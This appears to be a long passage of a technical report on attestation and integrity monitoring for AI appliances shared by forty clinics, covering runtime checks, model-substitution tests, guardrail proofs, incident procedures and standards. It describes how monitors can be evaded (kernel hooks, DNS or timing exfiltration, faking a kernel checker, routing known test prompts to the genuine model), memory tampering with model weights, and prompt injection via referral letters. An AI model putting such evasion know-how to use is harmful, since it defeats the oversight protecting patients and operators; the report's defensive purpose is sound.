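Connection encryption comes first because an attacker can record clinic 9's queries today and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. A patient's diagnosis from 2027 may still be sensitive in 2057, so the encryption has to hold for thirty years. Clinics can already use a hybrid method that combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on keys. An attacker has to break both to read the traffic.

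The cooperative's own signatures come next, including those on reference values and verdicts. Spina and colleagues require a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-DSA for these. The change is less urgent for everyday checks, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to answer today's nonce. It matters more for evidence that the cooperative keeps. If clinic 9 wants to prove in ten years which model gave a harmful answer, the signature on the old record must still be hard to forge.

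The signatures that the hardware makes come last, because the processor, GPU or TPM maker chose the algorithm when it designed the chip and the clinics can't change it. Until the makers switch, a verdict with a post-quantum signature still depends on a quote signed with an older algorithm, so an attacker who can forge the quote can obtain a false verdict without forging the verdict's signature.

For this part, the algorithm and the hardware have the same refresh cycle. If the cooperative replaces eight of its forty appliances each year, replacing them all takes five years. If suitable machines go on sale in 2028, the last appliance with an old signing key would leave the network around 2033. The clinics can shorten this only by asking every supplier now whether a firmware update can change the attestation algorithm, and by preferring machines that allow it.

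## Detecting anomalies and removing a faulty appliance

Frequent checks help only if they examine the part of the appliance that has changed. Most of the evidence described so far is hashes of boot programs and files, and an attacker can do a lot of damage without changing those programs or files.

One way is to change memory while the machine is running. The AI server hashes the model as it loads, but the weights then stay in the graphics processor's memory, unchecked, until the next restart. A security bulletin from the consulting firm Ankura (2026) describes GPUThor, an attack developed at the University of Toronto that flips bits in the memory of several NVIDIA professional graphics cards, even with error correction switched on. An ordinary program running on the card could use it to corrupt data and might take over the host computer. According to the bulletin, there were no known real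 attacks using GPUThor. The clinics can lower the risk by letting only the AI server run programs on the card.

Attackers can also use inputs that the appliance is supposed to accept. MITRE describes an exploit that changes one value in a program's memory, which records whether a user is an administrator. The attacker runs no new code, so the files, processes and kernel all look normal. Hidden instructions in a referral letter work similarly, because the approved model reads them and may follow them.

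Hashes also can't catch a mistake in the approved files themselves, such as a wrong dose in the shared index.

### Checks on the running system

Spina and colleagues divide their runtime layer into checks on the kernel, which are the first four in this table, and checks on the programs that run above it:

| Check | What the monitor compares | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System call table | A hash of the table that links each program request to kernel code | Malware that intercepts requests, for instance to hide files |
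| Interrupt table | A hash of the table for handling hardware signals and errors | Malware that intercepts those signals |
| Loaded modules | Kernel add-ons against an approved list | A driver that nobody approved |
| Kernel memory | Internal records and pointers against rules that a healthy kernel obeys | Malware that edits the kernel's records to hide itself |
| Executed files | Hashes of programs and libraries loaded since boot | An unapproved program |
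| New processes | Each program start against a list of normal ones | An AI server that opens a command shell |
| Outgoing connections | Destinations against an approved list | Records on their way to an unknown server |
| System call pattern | The kinds and numbers of requests each program makes | A program that behaves unlike itself |

Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in clinic 23's AI server and opens a command shell. The process check should flag the shell. If the intruder then sends a file to an unfamiliar address, the connection check should flag that too.

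The gaps are fairly large. Linux has debugging features that let an administrator attach code to almost any kernel function. An intruder can use them to redirect the kernel without changing either table or loading a module. To find such code, the monitor has to list everything attached to the kernel and compare the list with what should be there. Spina and colleagues let a supplier omit this check if it discloses the gap, so the cooperative should ask whether the monitor includes it.

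The monitor also takes its reference values for the kernel tables from the machine itself, shortly after boot. This is probably because Linux puts kernel code at a different random address at each start, which makes it impractical to publish a hash in advance. But if malware changes a table before the first hash is taken, the monitor will treat the altered table as normal.

The connection check covers where data goes but not what it contains. An intruder can hide patient records in lookups to the domain name system, which nearly every computer uses to find internet addresses. Monitoring the names in those lookups is optional under the framework. Data hidden in ordinary traffic to an approved server, or in the timing of messages, would get past all the standard checks. The framework also provides little monitoring of the graphics processor, because makers have no standard way to report how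 the chip behaves while it runs.

Attackers can also target the monitoring tools. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors. Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the tool to the internet without a password. On hundreds of them, an outsider could have overloaded the tool until it crashed, leaving the operator unable to see what the GPUs were doing. The clinics should keep monitoring tools off the public internet and respond to a monitor that stops reporting as they would to an appliance that stops reporting.

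### Measuring the kernel before the programs

Most of these checks run on the system they examine, so an intruder who controls the kernel can feed them false data. Thomas and colleagues try to solve this problem with layering, measuring each component before the components that depend on it.

The order matters, as an example shows. Suppose the monitor checks the filter's settings file first and the kernel last, and an intruder already controls the kernel:

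1. The monitor hashes the settings file, which is still the approved one.
2. The intruder uses the corrupted kernel to replace the file with a bad one.
3. The intruder repairs the kernel.
4. The monitor checks the kernel and finds nothing wrong.

Both checks pass and the bad file stays in place. If the monitor starts with the kernel, the intruder has only seconds to corrupt it, between that check and the next.

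Thomas and colleagues built a complete system on this principle. It passes email from a restricted network to a more open one through four programs, which receive, rewrite, filter and forward each message. A clinic appliance that strips names from queries before sending them out would look fairly similar.

The design limits how many things need checking. Linux security rules confine each mail program, so other software can't interfere with it unless the kernel is corrupted. Each message gets a fresh process, so a malicious message can't leave a damaged program behind for the next one. Because the kernel has to keep running, a tool called LKIM re-examines it. The TPM holds the signing key and can use it only when the boot registers have approved values.

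The assumed adversary can log in as administrator, boot other software, send any message, and corrupt a running kernel and then repair it. But it can't alter the hardware or the UEFI firmware, and it isn't fast enough to corrupt something in the seconds between the start of a check and the action that relies on it.

They also assume that nobody has tailored an attack to this system's known weak points, which seems the hardest assumption to accept. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it is checking. The researchers showed that a corrupted kernel can turn off the file checks, and an attacker could then replace LKIM with a program that always reports good health. They sketch a fix using AMD's SEV-SNP that would give LKIM its own protected area and a read-only view of the kernel. The fix would suit the six protected servers, but the researchers haven't built it.

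In tests, the TPM withheld the signing key whenever a boot component was changed. LKIM detected a malicious kernel module at its next check, and the system detected or blocked every altered mail program. A formal analysis found no further attacks under its assumptions. The module test is weaker evidence than it sounds because the module came ready-made from a public test kit, published by Invary, which sells its own kernel checker.

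Attestation had little effect on performance. With an attestation every 15 seconds, the system handled 82,956 requests in ten minutes, against 84,060 without attestation, a drop of 1.3 per cent. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2.3 per cent longer. The published table lists a slowdown of 0.7 per cent for a web server, but the slowdown calculated from its figures for 15-second checks is 2.0 per cent. Each attestation took an average of 5.48 seconds, of which LKIM took 5.05. The researchers simulated the TPM in software, so a real chip would probably add some time, and none of their tests involved an AI model.

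### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* presented a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of how tampering with the underlying machine can change an AI model's reasoning. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report, the researchers altered a running model's weights in memory, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, they greatly raised the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no way to notice.

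An attacker would usually need network access to a component that manages or connects data-centre servers, and the operator would need to have left certain protections off. A desktop appliance may not contain such a component, but the protected servers probably will, since most servers have a management controller. NVIDIA warns that a compromise of that controller can be difficult or even impossible to detect. The clinics should put the controller on a separate network, or unplug it when nobody needs it.

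Eclypsium sells integrity monitoring for AI hardware, so it benefits when customers worry about this kind of attack. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Hashing the model file isn't enough to detect the attack, because the attack leaves the file on the disk unchanged.

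### Testing the model's answers

If nobody can inspect the weights in memory, the clinics can still check the model's outputs. The cooperative could record a clean machine's answers to a set of test prompts, then send the same prompts to each appliance once a week and compare the answers. For these tests the model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so that its answers don't vary because of random sampling.

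Healthy machines will still sometimes give different answers. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies between graphics processors and with how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with randomness turned off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The test should therefore compare short answers, such as a drug name or a yes or no, instead of whole paragraphs.

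Suppose a genuine appliance matches the recorded answer on 99 per cent of prompts and an appliance with a swapped model matches on 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and the cooperative would have to measure its own. If *p* is the chance of a match, *n* is the number of prompts and the test allows one miss, then

chance of passing = *p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹

With thirty prompts, the swapped model passes with a probability of 0.8³⁰ + 30 × 0.2 × 0.8²⁹, or about 1 per cent. The genuine appliance passes 96.4 per cent of the time and so fails about 3.6 per cent of the time. Other combinations give different trade-offs:

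| Prompts | Misses allowed | Swapped model passes | Genuine appliance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30 | 1 | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

At a failure rate of 3.6 per cent, one or two healthy appliances fail the test every week. The cooperative should probably double the number of prompts to sixty, because this lowers both error rates and takes little extra computation.

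More prompts don't help much against a subtle change. A lightly retrained model that matches on 97 per cent of prompts would pass the thirty-prompt test 77 per cent of the time. The change in Eclypsium's chest-pain example is even harder to catch. If only one of the thirty prompts concerns chest pain, a model with only that answer altered will miss once and probably pass. The cooperative should score its most dangerous topics separately and have a person review every mismatch on them.

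A dishonest owner could also learn the test prompts, send those to the real model and send everything else to the substitute. The verifiers should therefore mix the test prompts into ordinary traffic and replace them regularly.

Comparing appliances' answers is another test that owners can't easily prepare for. Clinic 9 already sends some questions about public guidelines to three appliances. If clinic 23's appliance disagrees with the other two on 10 per cent of these questions, while most appliances do so on 2 per cent, somebody should find out why. The comparison can't detect a fault that all three share.

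### Published tests for a substituted model

Customers of commercial AI services have the same problem, since they can't see which model they are paying for. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send each prompt several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent across a range of changes such as compression and retraining. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that didn't fit the weights Meta had published. A provider might compress a model simply to save memory, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty.

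*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, reports weaker results for tests that use only the text of the answers. These tests work poorly when the substitute is a compressed version of the same model, or when a provider swaps the model for only some queries. Tests that use the probabilities the model gives to each word work better, but many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

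Every member clinic has the full model, so the clinics can check one another's answers using the method in *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025). A machine sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its answer. A checker with the same weights recomputes the values and compares them, allowing for small rounding differences. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the two sides used different kinds of GPU. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Because the checker has to see the prompt, the clinics should use the method for public questions and test prompts, not for patient queries.

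None of these methods replaces attestation. An owner could run the genuine model, produce the right fingerprint and still copy every query.

### What a proof that a filter ran doesn't show

Sometimes a user mainly wants to know that a safety filter checked the answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way to prove this without revealing how the rest of the system works:

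1. The developer puts a public filter inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and out of the AI agent.
2. A TEE starts the wrapper and measures it. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent.
3. When a user asks a question, the wrapper runs the agent and the filter and produces a response.
4. The TEE signs a statement that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and the response.
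5. The user compares the measurement with the published wrapper and checks that the hash matches.

The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Running inside the TEE slowed the filters and the agent by 25 to 38 per cent, and signing added about a tenth of a second. Their cloud machine costs about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

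The proof shows that the filter ran, but the filter can still misclassify messages. In the experiments, the content filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, so about 46 in every 100 would pass through with a valid proof. Of the messages it flagged as unsafe, 41 per cent were safe. A separate fact-checking filter caught 81 per cent of false claims, but 29 per cent of its warnings were wrong.

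A malicious developer can also study the public filter and look for wording that gets past it. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, and a bug in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

The content filter in their test system was itself an AI model run by an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the service but not the model that replied. A clinic should avoid this gap by running its filter on the same attested machine as the main model.

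### Fifty-eight false alarms a day

Checking each of the forty appliances once a minute means 57,600 checks a day. If healthy machines fail 0.1 per cent of them, the cooperative gets about 58 false alarms a day. If a real intrusion happens once a month and the monitor always detects it, there will be more than 1,700 false alarms for each real one, and whoever receives them will soon stop looking at them.

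Checking the six protected servers every minute and ordinary appliances on the slower schedule proposed for them reduces the total to about 16,300 checks and about 16 false alarms a day.

A second check helps more when errors are independent, because a healthy appliance then fails twice in a row only once in a million times. Even at 57,600 checks a day, that's about one false alarm every 17 days. Spina and colleagues recommend that a verifier be able to demand a new measurement without waiting for the next scheduled one.

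Many false alarms aren't random, though. If clinic 14 installs new appointment software that isn't on the process list, the process check may fail every minute until somebody approves the software. The monitoring software should group these failures into one case. It should also keep the first alarm when the second check passes, since an intruder may have left between the two checks.

It helps to know which check failed. File hashes don't change by chance, so a mismatch means somebody changed the file or the reference value is wrong. Behaviour checks rely on a guess about what is normal, so they will probably cause most of the false alarms.

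### The verdict table

Spina and colleagues combine the results of the checks according to a fixed table. In simplified form, with the graphics processor counted as hardware, it looks like this:

| Hardware and firmware | Software and model files | Kernel | Program behaviour | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The machine keeps its access |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Alert | Alert | It keeps its access, and somebody gets a warning |
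| Fail | Any | Any | Any | Fail | It loses access at once |
| Any | Fail | Any | Any | Fail | It loses access at once |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Any | Fail | It loses access |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | It loses access |

A failure in any layer overrides passes in the others. Operators can define failure for each layer, but they can't change this rule. Hardware and file checks have no alert level, which makes sense because their results leave little room for doubt.

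The alert level lets operators run the behaviour checks in a learning mode, where the monitor records anything unusual without removing the machine. If an intruder is already on the machine, however, the operators may come to accept the intruder's activity as normal. The cooperative should therefore learn the profile on a freshly installed spare appliance and copy it to the others.

For the clinics, an unknown kernel module or an AI server that opens a command shell should probably count as a failure. An odd pattern of system calls should only raise an alert. If a program tries to contact an unfamiliar address, the appliance can block the connection and raise an alert, which protects the data without taking the clinic out of the network. An appliance that fails a set of test prompts should get a second set, and be suspended if it fails that too.

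### Removing and readmitting an appliance

Say the kernel check fails on clinic 23's protected server at 10:15, and a second check a few seconds later fails as well. The cooperative could respond like this:

1. **Cut off access.** The verifiers publish the failure and cancel the server's credentials. The other clinics close their connections to it.
2. **Withdraw keys.** The key server refuses any further requests, and the cooperative replaces every shared key the machine held.
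3. **Save the evidence.** Before anybody restarts the server, a technician collects a fresh quote, the logs, the lists of processes and connections and, if possible, a copy of the memory. The technician then copies the disk, and two people sign a hash of the copy.
4. **Find out who is affected.** The cooperative lists every query the server handled since its last good check. Clinics that sent patient data may have to notify patients or a regulator, and their doctors should review the answers they received.
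5. **Reinstall everything.** The technician wipes the disk and installs the firmware and software again from signed copies.
6. **Enrol the machine again.** It gets new keys and goes through the whole procedure with two witnesses, as if it had just arrived.
7. **Start with harmless work.** For a week, the server answers only public questions, and the cooperative compares its answers with those of two other machines.

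Step 3 is easy to skip because everybody wants the server running again. But reinstalling destroys most of the evidence, and even a restart clears the memory and the TPM's registers. The saved copies may contain patient records, so they should be encrypted and kept at the clinic.

The last good check in step 4 is only a starting point for dating the intrusion. If the intruder used one of the blind spots described above, the appliance may have kept passing checks after it was compromised, and the logs may contain evidence of an earlier date.

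Reinstalling the operating system alone may not remove the intruder. Eclypsium's 2019 work on Cloudborne described malicious code that stayed hidden in a server's management controller when the server passed from one customer to the next. If the maker offers no trustworthy way to reinstall the controller's firmware, the cooperative should replace the mainboard. An appliance with a broken seal still cannot keep its old hardware identity, no matter what is reinstalled.

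### When a member contests a removal

A failed check shows that something about the machine doesn't match what the verifier expects, but not who caused the mismatch or whether anyone did anything wrong. The owner of clinic 23 may have tampered with the server, but an outside intruder, a faulty update or an outdated reference value could produce the same result.

The cooperative should separate suspending a machine from punishing a member. Software can suspend a machine within seconds, without a hearing, because a wrong suspension does the network fairly little harm. A clinic whose machine is suspended can still use its own records and send its queries to other protected servers. Fining or expelling the clinic should require a decision by people who have seen the evidence.

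The membership agreement could give the owner these rights:

- to learn the same day which check failed, what value the verifier expected and what it found
- to have a verifier that took no part in the first verdict repeat the check on the saved evidence
- to bring in an outside technician, who can examine the disk copy under a confidentiality agreement
- to get a decision within, say, five working days from three members chosen by lot, none of whom runs a verifier

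The machine should stay suspended during an appeal, because otherwise a dishonest owner could appeal just to keep receiving queries. If the appeal shows that the reference value was wrong, the cooperative should correct the value, restore the machine and record the mistake where all members can see it. It should also treat honest errors leniently, because a clinic that expects a fine for accidentally turning off a boot protection has a good reason not to report it.

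The panel may need to see details that the owner doesn't, because a full description of how the monitor recognised an intruder would help the next one avoid detection. But if the panel can't explain the failure even in general terms, it shouldn't expel anybody because of it.

### When many appliances fail together

If each healthy appliance independently fails 0.1 per cent of its checks, the chance that five or more of the forty fail in the same minute is less than one in a billion. When that many do fail together, the failures almost certainly have a common cause, as they did after the overnight kernel update.

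The timing of the failures can help identify their cause. If all forty appliances fail within a minute and none of them has restarted or installed anything, the fault is probably in the verifiers or their reference data. If they fail one after another over several hours, in an order that follows their connections to one another, an intruder may be spreading through the network. If the failures follow the update schedule, the update is the first thing to examine.

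Spina and colleagues recommend automatic recovery for large groups of machines, with human involvement depending on how serious the failure is. For the clinics, withdrawing access should stay automatic however many appliances fail, but reinstalling should not. Reinstalling would not fix a missing hash, and it would erase the evidence on every machine at once.

The cooperative could let the software rebuild up to two appliances a day and require a person to approve any more. It shouldn't limit suspensions in the same way, because an intruder who took over ten appliances at once would then keep eight of them in the network. While people look for the cause, each clinic can keep using its own appliance for its own patients, unless there are signs of a malicious update. In that case, the doctors should stop relying on the appliance's answers too.

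## Which parts need shared standards

The forty clinics could start most of this work without waiting for outside organizations such as Intel or the IETF. They can restart appliances every week, rotate test prompts and appoint five verifiers. But they can't issue certificates for another company's chips or make Intel and AMD servers produce attestation reports in the same format. Sorting the jobs by who has to act would keep the cooperative from waiting years for a standard it doesn't need, or writing membership rules that only a chip maker could carry out.

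### Who has to act

| Who | Work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic | Monitoring its appliance, setting its check intervals, hashing its own software | Other clinics can refuse its evidence, but they don't have to approve its methods |
| The cooperative, by contract | Admission, the three-of-five rule, the shared baseline, inspections, appeals | These rules bind only members, who have all signed the agreement |
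| Chip and system makers | Device certificates, firmware reference values, signed GPU reports | Only the maker holds the signing keys and knows what the firmware should be |
| Standards bodies | Formats for evidence, reference values, verdicts and certificate requests | Parties with no contract between them have to read one another's messages |

If a maker publishes no firmware hashes, the cooperative's technicians can record them from a spare appliance, though these won't reveal tampering at the factory. Makers have little excuse for not publishing hashes. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) explains that reference values can refer to a whole class of component, so one list can cover every unit in a product family.

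Device certificates have no such workaround. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that part of a machine's trustworthiness comes from design reviews, factory audits and physical security. A clinic can't audit a chip factory, so it can only accept or reject the maker's signature.

Custody endorsements involve more than one group, because the cooperative signs them but the chip maker supplies the identifier they refer to.

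The cooperative needs shared standards mainly for messages that cross its boundary. If all five member verifiers run the same program, the clinics can exchange verdicts in whatever format that program produces. But a chip maker with thousands of customers won't write a special list of firmware hashes for forty clinics, and an outside regional hospital can't be expected to support the cooperative's private format.

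### An Intel server and an AMD server

Suppose clinic 9 hosts a server protected by Intel's TDX, and clinic 23 hosts one protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Both servers have the same model of NVIDIA GPU. The clinics bought them from different suppliers, and each supplier included its own verifier software. Both machines are healthy.

Clinic 9's verifier can't read clinic 23's evidence, because Intel's and AMD's reports have different layouts and certificate chains, so it refuses a healthy machine. The suppliers could write translators, but with five kinds of hardware and three verifier programs they would need 5 × 3 = 15. With a common format, each kind of hardware and each verifier program needs only one, or 5 + 3 = 8 in total. Fewer translators also means less code that an attacker can target with malformed reports.

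Even if somebody writes the translator, a technician still has to copy the reference values by hand, because Clinic 23's supplier publishes them as a table on a web page. A 384-bit hash takes up 96 characters, and one wrong character makes the healthy server fail attestation. The technician has to copy the values again after every firmware update.

The clinics also need a shared rule for converting nonces. Clinic 9 sends a 64-byte nonce, which fits in either processor's report, but the GPU's report has room for only 32 bytes. Clinic 23's software keeps the first 32 bytes, whereas clinic 9's verifier expects a hash of the whole nonce, so the GPU check fails even though both methods are reasonable. The draft on certificate requests by Tschofenig and colleagues allows for components that need a converted nonce, but it leaves the conversion rules to other specifications.

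A mismatch in how clinics interpret the verdict is dangerous because it can let in a compromised machine without anyone noticing. The other mismatches lock out a good machine, which somebody will soon notice. If clinic 23's verifier gives each machine a score from 0 to 100, but clinic 9's software reads 0 as a failure and any other number as a pass, clinic 9 will send its queries to a badly compromised machine that scores 12.

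### Where each standard stands

Most of the missing formats are in progress at the IETF. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless renewed. A working group can adopt a draft, revise it and put it through a last call for comments. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, then reviews it before publication as an RFC. Some RFCs only provide information and are not standards.

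The table follows the IETF status pages *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* for that group's documents on attestation formats and *Limited Additional Mechanisms for PKIX and SMIME (lamps)* for that group's documents on certificate requests.

| Document | Purpose | Body | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATS Architecture, RFC 9334 | Shared roles and vocabulary | IETF | Published January 2023, for information only |
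| Entity Attestation Token (EAT), RFC 9711 | A signed container for claims about a device | IETF | Proposed Standard since April 2025 |
| Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) | Reference values and endorsements | IETF | Draft 12, 1 November; in working-group last call |
| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI) | A vocabulary for verdicts | IETF | Draft 11, 30 October; with the working group |
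| EAT Attestation Results (EAR) | A message that carries the verdict | IETF | Draft 6, 19 November; with the working group |
| Freshness nonce for certificate requests | Proof that evidence in a request is new | IETF | Draft 10, 2 November; with the working group |
| ACME device attestation | Automatic certificates for devices that prove their identity | IETF | Draft 10, 10 August |
| Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) | Lets one component authenticate and measure another | DMTF | Published; version 1.4 dates from 2025 |
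| Attestation Framework, Part 2 | Design patterns for machines with several roots of trust | Trusted Computing Group | Release candidate, 31 March; public review |
| Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation | Evidence layers, intervals and rules for verdicts | MITRE-led working group | Draft 0.9.6; public review from 16 July |

RFC 9334 is the best known of these, but following it doesn't make products compatible. Birkholz and colleagues designed its architecture to be neutral about processors, protocols and the content of claims, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to exchange a message. EAT adds common names for claims and a common signed package, but a verifier still has to know which claims a particular device will send.

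CoRIM would replace the table on the supplier's web page. In *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose that each supplier describe the component it knows best, and they include device owners among the possible sources. The maker could therefore describe the firmware and the cooperative could describe the model, and a verifier could read both lists with the same code. A list can also set a minimum security version instead of a single hash, so the cooperative can rule out old firmware without listing every newer release. The draft allows several signatures on one list, which would suit a baseline that three people have to approve. However, the draft is 163 pages long, so smaller suppliers may put off implementing it. Veraison, an open-source verifier, already implements CoRIM, so the cooperative can try the format before the draft is final.

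AR4SI would prevent the mix-up over scores. Sokolov lists its four levels as affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. The cooperative's pass, alert and fail correspond fairly well to the first three. "None" means the verifier makes no claim either way. Sokolov points out that out-of-date evidence has no level of its own, so a recipient has to check the expiry time separately. The clinics could adopt these levels now, as long as they keep the translation in one small program they can update if the draft changes.

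When a device enrols, it normally requests a certificate in a single message, which gives the certificate authority no opportunity to send a challenge. The freshness draft (Tschofenig et al.) adds an earlier exchange in which the device collects a nonce. It depends on a companion draft that defines how to put evidence into the request. The companion has reached the IESG, which wants another revision.

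ACME is the protocol that many websites use to obtain certificates automatically. The extension by Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, would let the cooperative's certificate authority do the same for appliances:

1. The certificate authority sends the appliance a random token.
2. The appliance's hardware signs an attestation that covers the token and identifies the device.
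3. The certificate authority checks the attestation and issues the certificate.

An earlier version by Weeks, Mallaya and Rajala (2026) deliberately supports makers' existing formats, including those for TPMs and Apple devices, and leaves the certificate authority to check each format in detail. That makes it useful early, but the authority needs separate code for each maker. Liu, Ounsworth and Richardson (2026), in *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Remote Attestation Identifier and Challenge Type*, propose a vendor-neutral alternative, in which the authority can request evidence or a finished verdict in any format that a common wrapper supports. The clinics, which use both Macs and TPM machines, would probably start with the extension by Weeks and colleagues. That extension isn't finished either. The IESG asked for final comments in early 2026 and again in May (IESG, *Last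 Call*, 2026), and the August version was still a draft.

DMTF, an industry body for computer management standards, designed SPDM for use inside a machine. A processor or management controller uses it to request the identity and signed measurements of a GPU, drive or network card. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already use it for their attestation reports. Version 1.4 added post-quantum algorithms, which makers still have to build into their chips.

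The two frameworks at the bottom of the table give guidance on combining the pieces. The Trusted Computing Group warns in its draft, "Readers should not design products based on this document." MITRE isn't a standards body, so its framework will matter only if suppliers adopt it or a standards body takes it over. Its working group also plans to release open-source software, which might help forty clinics more than the text.

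The cooperative doesn't have to wait for any of these drafts. It can ask each supplier to publish its hashes in a signed, machine-readable file for now, and to promise to supply CoRIM files once the format is final.

### What nobody has standardised yet

Some of the clinics' needs aren't covered by even an adopted draft. The RATS page also lists 35 related documents that the working group hasn't adopted. Several have promising titles, but any of them could expire within six months.

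The most basic gap is the lack of a standard way to measure a model file. Two clinics can hash the same model and get different results because one hashes the whole file and the other hashes a list of 64-megabyte pieces. A shared standard would have to specify which files count, their order, the piece size and where the result goes in the evidence. Sokolov notes that not every deployment commits to the engineering needed to measure the model at all. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation published a method for signing all of a model's files together, which covers the publisher's side. An unadopted IETF draft on model loading, last revised on 25 November 2026, covers the appliance's side. The RATS working group could connect the two. Model publishers would also have to sign their releases, preferably including the compressed versions that clinics run.

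Behavioural drift also needs a shared record format. Any verifier can interpret a hash mismatch, but a report of "unusual behaviour" means little unless the recipient knows the monitor's baseline, the period it covers, and how far the machine departed from it. A useful record might show that clinic 23's appliance gave the expected response to 26 of 30 test prompts, that healthy machines do so for at least 29, and which release set that threshold. MITRE's working group is well placed to write the first version, since Spina and colleagues already separate alerts from failures. The IETF could then turn it into a standard message, and a draft on behavioural evidence already exists, though it has not been adopted.

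GPU reports also lack runtime data that would help a verifier, such as memory errors, unexpected resets and mode changes. Monitoring tools already collect much of this data, but it passes through the host's software, where the owner can edit it. To prevent this, GPU makers would have to design the chip to sign the data itself. DMTF could define the common fields, because its SPDM standard already carries signed measurements from a component to its host.

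Intel's endorsement format for custody is still an unadopted draft, last revised on 28 September 2026. It builds on CoRIM, so the RATS working group could generalise it without starting again. AMD, NVIDIA and the companies that build Arm chips would each have to provide a stable identifier and document when a reset changes it. The working group has adopted drafts on a machine's location and environment, but location doesn't establish custody, because an unauthorised person can control a server that is at the expected address.

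Poorly connected machines have no agreed refresh interval. The forty clinics can set their own by contract, but they need a standard way to tell outsiders what they chose. If a verdict included the appliance's reporting interval, a hospital could distinguish a rural clinic that reports every six hours from a city clinic that has stopped reporting. The RATS working group could add that field to EAR. MITRE could add rules for poorly connected machines to its framework, which now has a 60-second default. A cooperative's outage records would be useful in a response to MITRE's call for comments.

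### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the most important law for the appliances themselves. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, and its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. The timetable that the EU adopted in 2024 has four dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that assess products |
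| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates |

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so it should help the clinics with appliances they bought earlier.

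The secure-design duties apply only to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older products that somebody substantially modifies. Manufacturers of these products have to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers when support ends. If the cooperative buys its forty appliances in mid-2027, it gets none of this by law, so it should put the same terms in the purchase contract.

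The act requires products to protect programs and settings against changes that the *user* hasn't authorised, and to report corruption. Secure boot and measured boot are obvious ways to do that, but the act doesn't require attestation or name any of the formats in the table. European standards bodies are writing standards to support the act, and products that meet them will be presumed to comply. If those standards refer to particular attestation formats, suppliers will have a much stronger reason to support those formats.

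The cooperative should also find out whether it counts as a manufacturer. It probably does if it sells a finished appliance to other clinics under its own name, but probably not if it only configures machines for its own members. If a supplier sells the appliance as a medical device under the EU's medical device regulation, that regulation's security requirements apply instead of the Cyber Resilience Act.

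Data protection law applies regardless of who made the machine. When clinic 9 sends patient data to clinic 23 for processing, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation will usually require the clinics to have a written contract and security suited to the risk. An attestation record can help clinic 9 show that it checked the server, but it doesn't replace the contract. MITRE has published an annex that maps its framework to several sets of rules, including HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The mapping can help an auditor find the relevant evidence, but it doesn't certify compliance.

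### Who decides what owners may run

Attestation gives the companies that certify chips a say in who can join a network. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made what is probably still the best case against it. He argued that most security features protect a computer's owner from outsiders, but attestation also lets outsiders enforce their own rules against the owner. A website or business partner can refuse to deal with any machine that doesn't run software it approves of, even when that software works against the machine's owner.

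The Vin Patel Dispatch's *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a short newsletter item, applies this worry to AI. It argues that if regulators or large customers insist on attestation, people will be able to run "trusted" AI only on certified chips, and a few makers will become permanent gatekeepers.

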